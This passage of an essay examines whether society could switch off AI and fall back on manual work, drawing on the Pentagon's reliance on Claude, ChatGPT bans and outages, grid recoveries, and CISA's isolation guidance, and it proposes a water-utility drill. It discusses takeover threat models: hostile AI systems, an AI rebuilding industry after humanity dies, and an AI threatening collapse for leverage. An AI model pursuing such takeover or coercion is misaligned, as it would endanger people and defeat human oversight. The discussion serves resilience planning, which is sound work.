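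The courts have reversed part of the ban. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the order to federal agencies and the wider ban on contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Hegseth had also blacklisted the company under a second law. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld that blacklisting in September. In October, a bipartisan group of former officials asked the judges to reconsider, as Vincent reported.

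The Pentagon officially considered Anthropic a danger to national security but kept using its product, Claude, in a war, which is awkward for anyone who argues that AI can just be switched off. Officials could have stopped at once if they had been willing to let analysts work without Claude, but neither they nor Anthropic wanted that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it was a priority that troops should not lose "important tools in the middle of major combat operations" (Fortune, 2026). Claude stayed in use at least as much because people were reluctant to stop as because they were unable to. As a result, nobody learned how well the analysts would have managed by hand.

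The comparison with a dangerous AI is imperfect because the dispute was about who could set conditions on the use of Claude, and nothing suggests that officials thought the model was hostile. If they had, they might have cut it off the same day and accepted the damage. Stanley's estimate implies that those operations would then have gone more than a month without a replacement.

Michael told reporters that depending on a single model had been a mistake, no matter who made the model. The Pentagon now uses several, which protects it much better against losing one supplier but would not help if all of them had to stop. Some officials are also making work without AI rarer. One told Vincent that staff are under orders not to bring work to the official's office until they have run it through AI at least once.

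A second official, who pays for Claude at home, said that it did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. This is one person's impression, and it compares AI with other AI rather than with manual work. Still, it suggests that an organisation can replace an AI system and get much less work out of the replacement.

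### Why OpenAI brought GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without notice, removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through a separate service, but ordinary users could not. Many complained. Some had built routines around the old model, and others missed its warm conversational style or had come to treat it as a companion. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore it for paying subscribers, who had it back within days. He later said it was a mistake to remove models so suddenly when users depended on them in their work.

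These users could do without GPT-4o, because they had a newer model in the same chat window that scored higher on OpenAI's capability tests. They still got the decision reversed almost immediately, even though nobody's safety or income was obviously at stake. The researcher who spoke to the British Foreign Office had predicted this kind of emotional resistance.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would try again to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, which is probably several hundred thousand people given the size of ChatGPT's audience. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It had given two weeks' notice, and most users had already moved to newer models.

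This is a reason to withdraw an AI system gradually when there is time. OpenAI let most users leave the old model on their own before removing it, which reduced both the disruption and the number of people who objected. This method depends on having something better to offer, so people who had to give up AI altogether would probably not leave it in the same way.

### What Italy's ban did to programmers' output

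At the end of March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and an age check. Since people elsewhere in Europe kept ChatGPT throughout, economists could treat the ban as a natural experiment and calculate

effect of the ban = (change in Italy) − (change in comparison countries).

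Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries alike, such as a quiet week before Easter, but not the effect of something that happened only in Italy that week.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) applied this method to users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In the first two business days of the ban, Italian users became about half as likely to publish a release (a packaged version of a program that others can use), but their output then recovered. Total activity on the site did not change systematically among users who belonged to an organisation, so people seem to have kept working but finished less.

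The same study found that Italians turned to tools for getting around internet blocks, so some of them probably recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT rather than by working without it. This makes the quick recovery weaker evidence that people could return to manual work. The two lost days may partly reflect how long it takes to set up a foreign connection.

Later studies disagree about which users the ban harmed. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that it cut novices' productivity by 15.2 per cent and finds no significant change for intermediate or advanced users. It suggests that novices relied on ChatGPT too much, or lacked the expertise to keep up their output without it. It also says that novices had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, but the evidence for this is weak, because no group's productivity after access returned was significantly different from its level before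 the ban.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found almost the reverse over the first few working days. Less experienced users briefly produced more and better code, while experienced users slowed down on routine tasks. The two studies measure experience differently, which may explain some of the conflict. *Beyond Code* uses the number of months since a user joined GitHub, while the 2024 study counts anyone who opened an account in 2017 or later as less experienced, including some who had been on the site for six years. Neither measure shows how well somebody can program.

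The largest of these falls in productivity was 15.2 per cent, among novices, who still delivered about 85 per cent of their normal output. That is well above the 60 per cent that the hypothetical service in earlier examples needed, but it probably overstates manual capacity, because some of these people were still using ChatGPT or another AI tool.

ChatGPT had also been public for only four months when the ban began, so nearly everyone affected had recently been programming without it. A similar ban now would affect a much larger share of the work at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. Some recent hires there and elsewhere may never have worked as programmers without AI.

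Unplanned outages are another natural experiment, with the advantage that nobody can prepare for them. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that stock trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just been in the news. Investors were apparently using ChatGPT to interpret the news, and some of them traded less when they couldn't. But investors can usually delay a trade for a few hours, and an outage that short doesn't show what people would do if the system never came back.

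### Replacing an AI with people

All these users had an alternative, usually another AI system. The withdrawals are therefore mainly evidence of how easily one model can replace another. The time needed varies from a few minutes for somebody choosing a different chatbot to seven months for a military with classified networks. The withdrawals provide little evidence about a switch-off that removes the alternatives too. The hospitals and factories that lost their computers to cyberattacks are better evidence about that.

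A few organisations have replaced an AI system with people. In 2024 McDonald's ended a trial in which IBM software took spoken orders at more than 100 American drive-through restaurants, and employees went back to taking the orders. The change was easy because those restaurants still had employees cooking the food and handing it over. Most McDonald's restaurants had also never stopped taking orders by hand, so the company had plenty of people who knew how to do it.

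Commonwealth Bank of Australia came closer to losing the staff it could fall back on. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The workers' union said call volumes were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer calls. In August the bank admitted it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant, apologised, and let the employees stay. It found the mistake within weeks, while people who could do the work were still available. Had it taken a few years, the bank would have had to recruit and train replacements while calls kept coming in.

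## How strong is the case that society would recover anyway?

Commonwealth Bank could reverse its decision because the staff it needed had not yet left. Optimists expect a wider loss of AI to go much the same way, with people tolerating some disruption while they find substitutes and repair the damage. They have good reasons, but some hold only while most of society is working normally.

### Stopping only the faulty system

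When regulators find a fault in one type of aircraft, they ground that type and airlines fly others. People could treat AI the same way, because it consists of many products from many companies. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) wants data-centre operators to be able to stop one customer's misbehaving system without turning off the whole building or cutting its connections. Programs that hospitals and utilities run at the same site would then keep working.

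Customers who lost access to Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026 could still use its older ones. Older software without AI can also serve as a substitute. A utility that no longer trusts an AI forecaster can go back to the statistical program it used before, if it has kept the program and the data it needs.

But related systems may share the fault, because developers train models on overlapping data, copy one another's methods and sometimes train one model on the output of another. Jackson also warns that one customer's activity is hard to pick out from everyone else's in a shared data centre. He writes that working out what to shut down could be "impossible on any disaster-relevant timeline" unless responders and local AI firms have prepared.

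Suppose a hospital group uses ten AI systems and discovers that one is hostile. Investigators think each of the other nine has a 5 per cent chance of the same fault, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of the nine has it is about 37 per cent (1 − 0.95⁹). By the rule given earlier, the group should stop a system if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds C/L, the harm from stopping it divided by the harm from leaving a dangerous one running. If that ratio is 1 per cent for each system, the group should stop all ten, even though the other nine are probably sound. If the ratio is 20 per cent, it should stop only the system known to be hostile and accept a 37 per cent chance that at least one other hostile system keeps running.

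People who are not pessimists also have such doubts. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), forecasters who expect very rapid AI progress and academics who expect gradual change agree that people should treat every AI system as if its aims might differ from those its developers intended. They also expect tests to miss many such cases. A rival model is still a reasonable replacement for a chatbot, but using one to replace a system that prescribes drugs would require stronger grounds for trusting it than the fact that a different company made it.

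Stopping only the faulty system therefore works very well when people know what the fault is and where it is. When nobody can tell how far the fault extends, ordinary software is the better substitute, because a program people wrote before the AI existed cannot have inherited the AI's aims.

### How far AI has got in critical services

A switch-off would do less harm if nobody had put AI in charge of anything vital. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies must then build dependable products with it, and customers must reorganise their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, and adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious.

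Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. The two think safety is a major reason for this, since nobody can test a complicated model in every situation where it might be used. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

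Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They don't conclude that society is safe. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" of the defences against AI risks, so they are unlikely to be assuming that a fallback will be maintained without deliberate effort.

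AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, whereas the most aggressive adopters will determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital might spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but its doctors can start using a chatbot immediately. The essay cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

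These figures are good evidence of fast adoption but weak evidence of dependence. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes in a treatment plan has still written the plan. But unofficial use causes a different problem, because a hospital's emergency plan is unlikely to mention a tool the hospital never bought.

Control rooms seem to use AI mostly for advice. Grid operators use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, while people and conventional software decide which power stations run. Google went further in 2018 and let an AI system directly adjust the cooling in some of its data centres. It kept simpler automatic rules as a fallback, and operators could stop the AI at any time.

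Hospitals have adopted AI more widely. Federal figures show that 71 per cent of American hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic records by 2024, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. Many of these programs only estimate a patient's risk, and staff handle the treatment. Armed forces probably rely most on the newest models. AI Futures Project notes that the Pentagon signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in 2025, and that less than a year later the Pentagon was using Claude in a war and could not quickly replace it.

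Businesses are giving AI more freedom to act. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies using AI, in which almost a quarter used agents at least moderately but only a fifth had mature arrangements for governing them.

Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect that power and water companies could manage without AI today, but it gives little reason to expect the same of an army. It is also less reassuring about the future, because Narayanan and Kapoor predict that controlling AI will take up more and more of people's jobs. Bainbridge's argument about automation applies to such jobs, in which operators are responsible for work they no longer practise. An organisation could keep people in charge for decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and still lose most of its manual capacity over that period.

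### Two recoveries, and the help they had

Rebecca Solnit's *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009) describes disasters from the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 to Hurricane Katrina, and argues that most people respond with cooperation and resourcefulness instead of panic. If she is right, an estimate of manual capacity that counts only trained staff and written procedures will be too low. The actions of Norsk Hydro's pensioners and Ireland's nurses support her view, and two larger recoveries partly support it.

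At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Restarting a grid is awkward because most power stations need electricity to start. Spain got some through lines from France and Morocco, which were live again after 11 and 31 minutes respectively. It also had hydroelectric plants that could start without power from the grid, which is called a black start. Engineers had restored the whole Spanish transmission grid by about 4 a.m. the next day.

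Portugal is the more useful case because its only foreign connections run through Spain. For the first few hours it had to rely on two black-start plants of its own, one hydroelectric and one gas-fired. The first took more than three and a half hours to start, and the second took over an hour longer. A line from Spain began to help that evening, and Portugal's transmission grid was complete again just under 12 hours after the collapse.

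So a country can begin to recover while its only neighbour has the same problem. But Portugal relied more on preparation than on improvisation, having already arranged for those two plants to be available. Most equipment was also undamaged, and the engineers had no reason to suspect their own software. Several people still died, some from generator fumes.

Ukraine has since managed a much longer and harder recovery than the manual switching that followed the 2015 cyberattack. In October 2022, Russia began large missile and drone attacks on the grid. On 23 November, the attacks cut off most of Ukraine's consumers and disconnected its nuclear plants, which engineers reconnected within about two days. The government opened thousands of heated shelters where people could charge their phones. By the following April, crews had repaired enough of the system for Ukraine to resume exporting electricity.

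Foreign help was important throughout. Ukraine had joined the European grid three weeks after the invasion, so it could import electricity. Other countries sent transformers and generators, and the European Commission later organised the shipment of an entire disused power plant from Lithuania. Ukraine also needed roughly a third less electricity. But the recovery did not last. Attacks in the spring of 2024 took out about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand, and long power cuts returned that summer.

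By December 2024 Ukraine could import up to 2.1 gigawatts, or about 12 per cent of that peak. Help on this scale can be decisive for a service that is close to coping. If outsiders supply a share h of normal output, the earlier formula becomes

survival time = S / (e − m − h) days.

The hypothetical service with a manual capacity of 0.2 lasts 25 days on its own, five days too short for a 30-day recovery. If help from its neighbours, h, is 0.12, it lasts nearly 36 days and recovers in time. If the neighbours have lost the same AI system and need all their own output, h is zero and the service again lasts only 25 days.

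Both countries also had engineers who were used to running a grid, and Ukraine's crews kept getting practice because the attacks continued. The two recoveries are good evidence that people with skills and equipment can do better than their plans suggest, but neither shows how well people would improvise in a job that AI had been doing for years.

### If AI needs people too

Some optimists argue that a hostile AI would disable itself by bringing civilisation down, because its chips need electricity and people run the power stations, mines and factories. In an online debate in 2025, one participant argued that without people, power grids would collapse within days and generators would break down within weeks or months. On this view, an AI that caused a collapse would have no energy to build robots. Before it could do without human workers, it would have to automate much of the economy, which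 would give people time to respond.

Another participant replied with a thought experiment. Everyone on Earth suddenly dies, but one AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann keeps running on a chip with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. It collects more chips from houses and data centres, and each runs another copy of the AI. The robots build more robots from salvaged parts. Solar panels can work for 30 years and well-kept chips for decades, so the AI has plenty of time to restart chip production. It could use a slower but far simpler method than the industry's, since it has no competitors.

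The first participant had been picturing an AI that relied on the grid, and conceded that one with its own solar power could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully. But the thought experiment assumes that a single chip can run a mind like von Neumann's and that the robots are skilful enough to repair one another. It doesn't establish how soon either will be true.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, disagree about when AI will be able to sustain itself without people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He doubts that robots' hands will soon match human ones, and points out that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace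 a worker. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, and she expects that intelligence to improve quickly.

If AI does need people, a hostile system has a reason to keep them alive and the grid running. Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would destroy themselves as well. But she also thinks they could plausibly take over while people still did essential physical work. An AI could also threaten a collapse it did not want, as governments threaten wars they would prefer to avoid. And a system that malfunctions isn't following a plan to survive, so its need for people would not restrain it.

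None of this is evidence that people would recover from a collapse. The more fragile industry is, the more reason an AI has to protect it, but the harder it would be for people to restart. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know is unwritten. He meant this as a difficulty for AI, but people would face it too if they switched off an AI that had taken over the work.

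People have a large advantage in that they can live without chips. A country that could make no new processors for 20 years would be poorer, but it could keep its people alive if it found ways to run its farms, waterworks and power stations on the equipment it already had. Whatever the AI's motives, that would depend on the country's ability to operate them manually and its supply of spare parts.

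### Asking AI to help with the recovery

AI might shorten the recovery. Both camps in the Asterisk essay agree that AI may help defenders respond better to cyberattacks. AI could also reduce several of the delays described earlier, by reading a million lines of code much faster than people can or by writing the program that converts a hospital's records for an older system.

AI could make up for some lost skills. Cotra and Lee discuss a future in which people without expertise do physical work under an AI's direction, using cameras and earpieces. They are considering how AI might get by with few human experts, but a waterworks could use the same arrangement to put volunteers to work without months of training.

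All this is plausible if people have independent grounds for trusting the helper. A different company might have developed it from separate data, or somebody might have saved a copy offline before the trouble began. It also helps if people can check the results. Engineers can test a new pump program on a spare controller before connecting it to the pump. They cannot easily check an AI's assurance that a million lines of code contain nothing hostile, because they would have to read the code themselves, which is the work they wanted the AI to do. If people switched off many AI systems because they couldn't tell which were sound, a plan that starts with a sound one works only if they have since found a way to identify it.

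They might have to take the risk anyway. The service that can last 25 days and needs 30 to recover will run out of time without help. Suppose an AI helper could cut the recovery to ten days, but using it carried a 10 per cent chance of handing control to another hostile system. A manager with 25 days might reasonably accept that risk to save the service, whereas one with 50 days could do without the helper or spend the first fortnight testing it. Manual capacity is therefore valuable even if AI does most of the rebuilding, because it gives people time to check the AI first.

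### Would competition pay for resilience?

Critics expect organisations to stop maintaining manual fallbacks because they cost money and seldom earn any. Jackson makes the best case that organisations would have a commercial reason to keep them. He draws on *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that some accidents are inevitable in systems that have parts interacting in complicated ways and leave little time to correct errors. Jackson expects AI to make such accidents a regular part of life. Those who lose least to accidents may then benefit most from AI in the long run, even if others adopted it first.

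His recommendations include keeping a way to run infrastructure without AI, through manual operation or older systems. He accepts that this would be less efficient and would cost money to maintain. But he warns that if engineers redesign a system so that it cannot work without AI, its failures will be extremely difficult to deal with.

To illustrate the advantage, Jackson compares a country that gets advanced AI first with a runner-up that gets it later but suffers 5 per cent less from accidents. Let B be the yearly benefit of AI to each country, A the leader's yearly accident costs and T the length of its head start. If these stay constant, and the runner-up has no gains or losses before it starts, its total overtakes the leader's after

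T × (B − 0.95A) / (0.05A) years.

With a five-year head start and a benefit of 100, this takes about 16 years if accident costs are 90 and 405 years if they are 20. Competition therefore rewards resilience much more when accidents cost nearly as much as AI earns. Jackson agrees that it matters less when accidents cost little, but that is when the hypothetical water company cut its crew. By the time accidents cost enough to change the manager's mind, there might be nobody left to train a new crew.

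Jackson also recognises that a careless firm can harm a careful one. A firm may see its precautions as wasted money if a supplier's AI can still bring it down. He suggests that firms could form coalitions to protect themselves, or that governments could take the lead.

His case is stronger as advice than as a forecast. Many of the measures would be useful in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so they could pay for themselves even if AI never caused a disaster. They would also work when nobody knew whether an AI, a criminal or a foreign government was responsible, which players in RAND's exercises often struggled to establish. But he deliberately sets aside global catastrophe and does not claim that the same precautions would be enough if nearly everything failed.

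### One failure or many

How much reassurance the optimists can offer depends mainly on how many systems fail.

| Reason for optimism | If one system fails | If many fail at once |
|---|---|---|
| People can switch to another system | Strong | Rival models may share the fault, but older software still helps if people can run it |
| Critical services adopt AI slowly | Strong | Strong where people still do the work, weak where they only supervise it |
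| People improvise well | Strong, especially with outside help | Local skills and spares still help, but neighbours may have nothing to lend |
| AI depends on human industry | A hostile AI may hold back | Gives a reason not to plan a collapse, but does not prevent accidents or help people recover |
| AI can help to restore services | Strong if the helper is independent | Useful only where people can still establish that a helper is sound |

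If one system failed, most of these advantages would still be available together. A hospital could use a rival model while its staff handled urgent cases by hand and a neighbouring hospital took some of its patients. If many systems failed, the hospital could lose the rival model and the neighbour's spare beds on the same day. It would still have its stocks, any older software it had kept working, and whatever its staff could do. Whether those lasted until help arrived would depend on decisions the hospital had made years earlier. Portugal similarly depended, in its first hours without power, on two plants that were ready to start without power from the grid.

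## What would keep manual fallback working, and how could it be tested?

US officials now want operators of essential services to prepare for a crisis, as Portugal did with its two plants. On 5 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched CI (critical infrastructure) Fortify. CISA's *Industrial Control Systems* describes it as a nationwide initiative to help operators "isolate and recover" if a foreign state attacks their computers.

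### CI Fortify

CISA asks operators to assume that in a conflict their phone and internet connections, suppliers and contractors will be unreliable, and that attackers will already have some access to their operational technology. It then asks for two capabilities.

The first is isolation, which means cutting a plant's control systems off from the office network and outside companies while the plant keeps providing its service. An operator lists critical customers such as military bases, decides how much service they need, and works out which equipment can deliver it. According to CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation*, the resulting plan should "allow for safe operations for weeks to months while isolated".

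The second is recovery, in which operators document how their systems work, back up important files and rehearse for the possibility that isolation fails. Cybersecurity Dive quotes CISA's advice on "practicing the replacement of systems or the transition to manual". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) takes this to mean drills and tabletop exercises (in which staff talk through an imaginary crisis) as well as written plans.

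CISA had hackers in mind, not a decision to switch off AI. But an operator that can work in isolation would also be well prepared to lose an AI model that runs in someone else's data centre, because it has learned to do without that connection. It might be much less prepared to lose an AI system on its own servers. That system would keep running during an isolation drill, so the plant could pass the drill without anyone operating it by hand.

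CISA cannot compel anyone to take part in CI Fortify, but Crowell & Moring expect it to influence insurance disputes, litigation and future regulation. CISA offers assessments, which MeriTalk reports help operators find out what would prevent them from isolating and recovering their systems. By the launch, the agency had begun a pilot with a few operators. Nick Andersen, its acting director, would not name them, but told reporters that the work would concentrate on defence, public health and safety, and the economy.

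CISA may struggle to assess many operators. Its regional offices are central to the work, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that layoffs, retirements and forced relocations have hit them hard, though the agency had permission to hire 329 people. In September, CISA dropped six other free assessments because of concerns about workload, according to *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026). The head of an industry group told Geller that "severe budget cuts" had forced the agency to drop them.

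The main objection to CI Fortify is its cost. In CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026), Richard Forno of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, says it would require "a ton of resources on hot standby", and that many companies will not pay for them. James Winebrenner says most operators cannot list the outside companies they depend on. His company sells network security, so he has an interest in saying this, but an operator without such a list cannot know what it would lose in isolation.

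Some contracts also require industrial software to contact its maker's licence server, and TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* notes that such terms could stop operators from holding an exercise at all. CISA has asked suppliers to identify these obstacles.

### Rules and advice elsewhere

CISA modelled CI Fortify on Australian advice from October 2025, which says that Australian operators should be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. An operator can test itself against three months more easily than against "weeks to months". In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a more detailed guide with CISA and other partners. It advises operators to express their service target as a quantity, such as millions of gallons of water a day, and to test the isolation of all their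 vital systems periodically. It also warns that isolation will trigger manual processes, and that operators must consider how they would work manually for an extended period.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations in its October 2025 annual review to plan how they would keep running without their computers and to keep the plan on paper. After the attacks on Polish energy sites, it also urged operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for "severe" cyber threats, according to Industrial News' *NCSC urges CNI to plan cyber response*. Expectations are firmer for nuclear sites, where the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Preparation for and Response to Cyber Security Incidents* tells inspectors to expect a security plan that clearly sets out how the site would prepare for and respond to a cyber incident.

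The United States passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in December 2019, partly because Ukrainian crews had restored power by hand in 2015. The act created a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories would work with volunteer companies to study analogue, non-digital and physical controls for the grid. It required nothing of utilities that did not volunteer. By contrast, a 2018 law requires American water companies serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, prepare an emergency response plan, and review both every five years.

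Aviation regulators go further. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Binding rules also require airlines to train pilots in hand-flown departures and arrivals. At least once a year, captains must pass a proficiency check that includes a hand-flown approach with a simulated engine failure, so an examiner tests whether each captain can do part of the job manually.

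The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with switching AI off than with keeping a fallback. It covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires developers to give the people overseeing such a system a "stop" button or a similar way to halt it safely. Article 26 requires an organisation to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. But Article 15 says only that developers may make a system robust through measures that "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The Act could therefore require a waterworks to stop using its AI, but it does not require the waterworks to be able to operate without it. Other EU law does require essential operators to plan for business continuity.

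These provisions do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for AI in critical infrastructure and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and lifts.

| Rule or advice | Binding on operators? | Plan | Drill | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CI Fortify, US | No | Recommended | Recommended | Operators set a target, but need not show that they can meet it |
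| CI Fortify, Australia | No | Recommended | Recommended | Three months in isolation, with no duty to prove it |
| NCSC advice, UK | No | Recommended, on paper | Encouraged | No |
| Grid controls law of 2019, US | No | No | No | No |
| Water law of 2018, US | Yes | Required | No | No |
| FAA rules on manual flying | Yes, alongside advice | Training programme required | Required | Each captain passes or fails |
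| AI Act, EU | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Backup plans optional | No | No |

Only the aviation rules require anyone to measure manual performance. But each test covers one pilot in a simulator, and an airline does not have to show what share of its flights it could operate if automation failed across its fleet.

### Do plans and drills work?

Written plans are a poor guide to readiness because many are incomplete. In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that more than 70 per cent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 had violated basic requirements of the 2018 law. Some plans lacked whole sections. Hospitals seemed to do better in 2016, when federal auditors asked about their plans for losing electronic patient records. Almost all had a written plan, but only about two-thirds reported that it covered all four elements the auditors were checking.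 Neither the water inspections nor the hospital audit tested whether staff could carry out the plans.

Tabletop exercises can find gaps that are easy to miss when reading a single plan. *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War* (2025), published by MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government, describes a classified exercise about a long cyber conflict. More than 200 people from 70 organisations took part in December 2024. Many of their plans dealt with isolated events and did not allow for long outages or shortages. Participants relied on mutual aid that might fail if many regions needed it at once, and organisations often overestimated their backup communications.

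MITRE concludes that training people for manual operation is "a must". The tabletop exercise supports this only indirectly, since participants can discover that nobody planned to run the pumps by hand, but can't measure how much water they would get if they tried. A commentator in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* prefers realistic simulations because they build the "muscle memory" staff need under pressure.

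Live tests can reveal differences between organisations that would look equally well prepared on paper. In 2026, CISA's testers broke into a water facility and a government organisation. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that staff at the water facility quickly isolated the intrusion, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Results from two organisations cannot show how whole sectors would perform, and the exercise tested whether they could notice and stop an attack, not whether they could work by hand afterwards.

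In a test closer to a switch-off, the US Army cut the electricity to Fort Bragg, one of its largest bases, for about 12 hours in April 2019 without warning residents. It wanted to find out how the base would really respond to a cyberattack on its power supply. A realistic test causes some of the harm it is meant to prevent, and the base later apologised to residents.

Drills also have to be frequent, though the best evidence on frequency comes from a very different skill, resuscitation. In a trial published in 2019, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise on a manikin every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58 per cent of those who practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 26 per cent of those who practised every three months, 21 per cent every six months and 15 per cent every twelve months. An annual drill may therefore be too rare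 for a procedure that people must get right quickly.

Running a waterworks is slower and depends more on judgement, so those percentages do not apply to it. But judgement may need at least as much practice. A 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which combined results from 53 articles, found that people lose mental skills faster than physical ones when they stop using them. Casner's pilots showed the same pattern. A drill in which staff only turn valves would therefore not test the skills they are most likely to have lost.

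### A test for one water utility

Suppose a utility normally supplies ten million gallons of water a day to about 100,000 people. An AI system sets the pump schedule and the doses of chlorine and other chemicals. The utility's tanks hold one day's normal output, and its customers' essential needs come to six million gallons a day. The utility decides to run for three days without the AI or any other automatic control.

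Before starting, it agrees the test with the health regulator and chooses a mild week, when customers use only eight million gallons a day. The automated system stays on standby, and staff will turn it back on if the tanks fall below four million gallons or a water sample fails a safety check. They practise at one pumping station before extending the test, because the Australian Signals Directorate warns that testing only some vital systems may not reveal every dependency. For example, a pump controller might get its clock signal or staff logins from the office network.

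Someone outside the control room picks the date of the test, and the people on the roster that week do the work, because managers choosing a team would probably pick veterans. The utility disconnects the internet and any AI on its own servers, and staff put away their phones so that nobody asks a chatbot what to do. They set the chemical doses themselves, and a laboratory checks the water before it leaves the plant. Observers occasionally give an operator a false gauge reading to see whether the operator notices.

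Each day, the utility measures how much water it produces by hand and divides that by its normal output to get its manual capacity. It checks the measurement against changes in the tank levels. The results might look like this, in millions of gallons.

| Day | Produced by hand | Used by customers | In the tanks at the end | Manual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 0.75 |
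| 3 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 0.70 |

Staff were slow on the first day, but by the third they produced seven million gallons, a million more than the essential amount, so at first sight the utility seems to have passed.

However, 30 people achieved this by working 12-hour shifts, which they could not do for months. If output is proportional to hours worked, the same 30 people on eight-hour shifts would produce only about 4.7 million gallons a day. The tanks would have to supply the other 1.3 million gallons needed each day, and even if they started full, they would be empty after 7.5 days. The utility would need about 39 trained people to meet essential needs indefinitely. It could work this out only because it recorded hours as well as output.

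A utility running manually might run out of chemicals before its staff became exhausted. If manual operation uses 300 kilograms of chlorine a day and the utility stores 6,000, the supply lasts 20 days without a delivery. That is far short of Australia's three months, and training more staff would not make the chlorine last longer.

To measure recovery time, a separate team should try to build a replacement for the automated system on spare machines, using only offline copies and paper instructions, and without telephoning the supplier. Turning the existing system back on after three days does not measure it, because nobody has to rebuild anything. Suppose the team needs two days to prepare and then nine hours to restore and check the controller for each pumping station. With 12 stations and a ten-hour working day, the job would take 12.8 days, which is longer than the water would last. Two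 teams could finish in 7.4 days, about two hours before the tanks ran dry. That margin is too small to rely on, since one faulty controller would use it up.

Repeating the test would show how quickly manual capacity declines. With 39 trained people, capacity on normal shifts would be just under 0.61. If it fell by 0.05 a year without practice, it would drop below the essential 0.60 in about seven weeks, so the utility would need frequent practice or more people. With 45 people, capacity would start at 0.70 and take two years to reach 0.60 at the same rate, so an annual test would reveal the decline in time. The utility could then use its own measured rate of decline instead of a figure from pilots or nurses. It could also repeat part of the test without anyone who will retire within five years, to see how much capacity it could soon lose.

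### What the test would miss

The utility assumed that its customers could manage with 60 per cent of their normal water, but during the test they used as much as they liked. Reducing their use might be difficult. Andersen told reporters that energy companies can choose to supply one customer instead of another, while water systems are not really designed to do so. The utility could ask everyone to save water for a day and measure the response, though in a real emergency people might cooperate more readily, or might use more water by stocking up.

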